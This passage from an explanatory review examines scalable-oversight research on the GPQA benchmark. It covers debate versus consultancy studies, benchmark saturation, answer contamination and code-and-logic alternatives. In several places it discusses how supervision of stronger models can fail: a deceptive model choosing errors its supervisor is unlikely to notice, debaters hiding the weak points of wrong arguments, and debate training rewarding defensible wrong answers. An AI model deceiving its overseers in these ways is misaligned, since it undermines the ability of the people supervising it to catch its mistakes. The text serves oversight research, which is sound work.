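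Online research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms a few correct details in a wrong answer may then trust its conclusion too. The researchers offered the second wave of participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer, but this didn't remove the effect.

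Another possibility is that GPT-4 made mistakes on questions where the online evidence is misleading, so that even an unbiased researcher would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Checking how the unaided group did on those questions would help separate the two explanations. Either would be a problem on GPQA, whose wrong options are designed to attract people who understand only part of the subject.

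The 2026 debate study by Carro and colleagues, which involved 507 people in five experiments, looks more encouraging. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one experiment, and corresponds to 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after it. Each judge read one debate. The rise is statistically significant, but the starting score was unusually low, so the average would have moved back towards 50% if all the judges had simply guessed again. The final score is not clearly better than guessing.

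In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered individually before discussing it in groups. The reported percentages correspond to a rise from 66 to 80 correct out of 127 in one, and from 53 to 57 out of 105 in the other. Across the three experiments, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline figure of 16, but it comes from 324 people, and the final score is well above chance. Group discussion added almost nothing to accuracy.

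AI judges did not consistently benefit from reading debates on the same topics. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It also did no better than random guessing after the GPQA debates, so its failure there may have more to do with the model than with the difficulty of the questions. A human judge might have benefited more from the same transcripts.

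The human result also has a weakness in its comparison with consultancy. Carro and colleagues had the consultant argue for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others, so trusting it was no better than guessing. They did not compare debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own side. Such a consultant would probably have been right most of the time, since several of the AI judges answered over 85% of these questions correctly before reading any debate. A person who simply believed it would then have scored far above 58%. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

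## Is GPQA still useful for oversight research now that models outscore the experts?

Rein and colleagues intended GPQA for models well ahead of the GPT-4 of 2023, but a model outscored experts on it in less than a year. The table gives scores for leading models since then. Two come from *GPQA Diamond*, a results page kept by the model-testing company Vals AI.

| Model | Date | Questions | Score (%) | Tester |
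|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Before the diamond filter | 39 | Rein and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Diamond set | 50.4 | Anthropic |
| o1 | September 2024 | Diamond set | 77.3 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Diamond set | 91.7 | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Diamond set | 95.5 | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Diamond set | 96.3 | Artificial Analysis |

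The change of question set explains none of the rise, since Anthropic put GPT-4 at 35.7% on the diamond set.

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts OpenAI had recruited, who got just under 70%. Much of its lead came from physics. According to OpenAI, o1 answered 92.8% of the physics questions correctly, but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI didn't give the experts' scores by subject, so o1 may still have been behind the chemists. Models took a little longer to pass the original validators, who scored 81.3% on the diamond set, though the filter used to select its questions had raised that score. Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2% and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at 84.1%.

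A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham argues that GPQA "was only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its release. He considers this a success, because some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were saturated as soon as o1 appeared. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treated GPQA as the typical case of an obsolete format. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA from its main index in September, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. On Vals AI's list, 26 models score between 90% and 95.5%, a range of about ten questions.

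### When the model is above the experts

When a frontier model answers GPQA questions, the experts' judgment can no longer settle whether the non-experts overseeing it succeeded. If an expert answers 70% of the questions correctly, a model answers 96%, and their errors are independent, the model alone is right on about 29% of the questions and the expert alone on about 3%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the model about ten times in eleven. Real errors won't be independent, and an expert with several hours and the model's full argument would do better than this. But an expert's quick objection to the model's answer is now weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

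The few remaining errors are also hard to interpret. GPQA Diamond Plus marks 191 of the 198 diamond questions as reliable, which is 96.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%. The model may answer every reliable question correctly and miss only the seven doubtful ones. The totals are equally consistent with a model that matches the official answer on all seven doubtful questions and gets about seven reliable ones wrong, which would put its accuracy on the reliable questions at 96.2%. The second case is plausible, given Rein's point about models predicting question writers' mistakes. To distinguish the two cases, specialists would have to recheck the model's answers to the individual questions.

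Even if all seven errors were real, they would be too few for an experiment on catching mistakes. If a judge caught five of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's true success rate would run from 29% to 96%, so the judge could be anywhere from poor to excellent. A judge who approved every answer without reading it would catch none of the errors but still have an overall accuracy of 96%.

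### What a saturated test can still do

These problems affect only experiments that supervise a frontier model's own answers and need experts to check the result. The GPQA experiments so far have used the answer key instead of experts, and the key doesn't become less accurate as models improve.

Researchers can also have the judge supervise an older or smaller model. On the diamond set, Vals AI reports scores of 53.8% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 61.6% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Both fit between GPQA's non-experts and experts much better than GPT-4 did in 2023. GPT-4o also leaves about 91 wrong answers for a judge to catch, compared with seven for GPT-6 Astra. An experiment without human participants could use GPT-3.5, which scores 30.6%, as the judge.

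Researchers can still use a strong model in oversight experiments by instructing it to argue for a wrong answer, as Kenton's team did with Gemini. This produces a misleading argument for every question, however few mistakes the model makes by itself. Judging these arguments may even be harder than catching unintentional mistakes, because a model that can work out the right answer can also hide the weak points in its argument for a wrong one. But this test doesn't measure how often a judge would catch the errors the model makes when nobody has assigned it a side.

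*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, defends saturated datasets on similar grounds. It argues that an oversight method is supposed to help a weak judge, and the judge's weakness doesn't depend on what the best model can do. Experiments can therefore still test whether a method helps non-experts or small models evaluate a model of middling ability. The marked errors also help expose judges who rely on a shortcut that would fail on harder problems. The paper adds that unsaturated datasets are especially useful, because methods that work on them may be more likely to work on future models.

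The argument seems right, but it assumes that the judges are still weak on these questions and that the result will carry over to stronger models. Both assumptions are less safe for GPQA now than they were in 2023.

### Answers in the training data

GPQA has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen the questions and answers during training. Vals AI even shows five of the questions with worked solutions on its results page. When Artificial Analysis removed GPQA from its index, it also doubled the weight of private, held-out test data to 40% to give developers less opportunity to game the results.

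Memorisation probably doesn't account for most of the rise in scores. Burnham, who builds such tests, is "pretty sure" that models with high diamond-set scores can also answer new questions of the same kind. Testing the models on new questions written to GPQA's standard would give better evidence than this informed opinion.

Memorised answers affect an oversight experiment differently from a ranking. If the judge has memorised the answers, it will do well without help, leaving little room for the oversight method to improve its score. Researchers can detect this by running the judge alone. The two small judges in Jiang's experiment scored about 25% alone, so they evidently hadn't memorised those questions. Memorisation by a debater is harder to detect. The debater can pick the right option without necessarily being able to explain why it is right, and it may make up a justification that a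 careful judge would rightly reject, which would make debate look worse than it is.

Human judges haven't memorised the answers, but they may come across the published ones while searching the web, as may an AI system that searches for the judges. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines this problem in AI research agents, using six sets of medical questions. Its main experiments use an agent whose search queries and visited pages can be inspected. A new GPQA experiment could record its human participants' queries and page visits too, and discard any attempt in which someone found the answer key.

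### Non-experts who can ask an AI system

The non-experts who scored 34% had web access but no AI system that could answer the questions. On Vals AI's list, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.4% and takes about 20 seconds per question, while the original non-experts took over 35 minutes. Each answer costs roughly three cents at the listed prices. If Rein's team repeated the test today with the same "unrestricted" access, a participant could beat the experts by pasting each question into such a model and copying the answer. No published study appears to have retested non-experts under these conditions.

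Researchers can forbid AI assistance, but the ban would be difficult to enforce with freelancers working at home. It also looks as artificial as the lack of a search engine in Bowman's experiment, since real supervisors will have AI systems.

It is reasonable to restrict participants' use of AI. A participant who asks Gemini for the answer has a trustworthy system about as capable as the one being supervised, and scalable oversight is meant for supervisors who lack one. A better rule might be to allow AI help up to a fixed level. Participants could use a weak assistant such as GPT-4o mini, which scores 44.2% on the diamond set, while judging arguments from a much stronger model. Researchers would then need to measure a new baseline for non-experts who have the weak assistant but see no arguments, because the published 34% figure wouldn't apply.

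### From weak models to strong ones

The hardest problem for the *FindTheFlaws* defence is that an oversight method may work on a mid-level model and fail on a stronger one. A weak model's wrong answers on GPQA often come from missing knowledge or careless algebra. The errors that a model with 96% accuracy still makes are presumably subtler, and a deceptive model could choose errors its supervisor was unlikely to notice.

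Some evidence suggests that oversight becomes harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games, including debate. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. The same paper cites an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Whether oversight keeps up then depends on whether models improve faster at criticising answers or at writing answers that are hard to criticise.

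Recchia and colleagues describe how debate could fail on harder questions even between equally skilled debaters. A model may pick the right answer using patterns it can't put into words. If a wrong answer is easier to defend, training the model to win debates could teach it to choose the wrong one. This may happen more often as questions get harder and more of the model's success comes from judgement it can't explain step by step.

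GPQA could be useful for testing whether an oversight method keeps working as models improve, because models of very different ability have already been scored on it. Vals AI lists 138 models, with diamond-set scores from 27% to 95%. Researchers could keep the same judges and have successively stronger models argue for assigned answers, both right and wrong. If the judges' accuracy fell steadily as the models improved, a success with GPT-4o would be a poor basis for predicting results with stronger models. If accuracy stayed level up to the strongest models, that would be some evidence that the method keeps working, at least on multiple-choice science questions.

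### Code and logic as an alternative

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal used a different kind of test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). They surveyed the available benchmarks, found that most were "either saturated or noisily labeled", and picked the hardest tasks they could find with answers a program can check. These were 976 competitive programming problems, where an answer must pass a set of test cases, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

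In each debate, a stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. A judge that approved all of GPT-6 Astra's GPQA answers would have 96% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 49%.

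The last column of the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself, based on a review of the judges' written reasoning. The consultancy figure comes first, followed by the debate figure.

| Task | Debater (score alone) | Judge (score alone) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2) | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
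| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2) | Qwen3-4B (52.0) | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0) | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5) | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8) | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements without testing them. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were present or absent together, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone. Five pairings is also a very small sample, and the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for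 the judge.

Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Their false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

Before running a debate experiment on GPQA, researchers could check for the same two conditions by scoring the critic and judge separately against the answer key. If the finding carries over to science questions, a debate on GPQA Diamond Plus with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3-mini as critic and GPT-4o as judge would probably achieve little, because GPT-4o detected flawed solutions about as well as either critic.

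Moving to code and logic gives more reliable labels but loses the expertise gap that made GPQA attractive for oversight. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require no specialist knowledge, so a person judging them isn't in the position of a chemist faced with a quantum physics problem. The code and logic judges could also often work through the solution themselves. The researchers say they haven't tested whether their result extends to tasks without a programmatic check.

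The move to ARC-AGI-2 also didn't escape saturation for long. ARC Prize's *Results*, the puzzle makers' own page, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, though possibly on a different selection of puzzles from the 120 in the experiment. That score doesn't invalidate the May experiment, because its debaters solved only about 60% of the puzzles. The same reasoning applies to a GPQA experiment with a model of that level.

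Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, one of the replacements it recommends for GPQA, would suit oversight research on frontier models fairly well. It collects mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Researchers could therefore reliably check a judge's verdict on a proposed solution even though no expert knew the answer beforehand. Such problems are hard to find, and Epoch AI treats each one as a case study, so they are unlikely to provide the hundreds of comparable questions that GPQA does.
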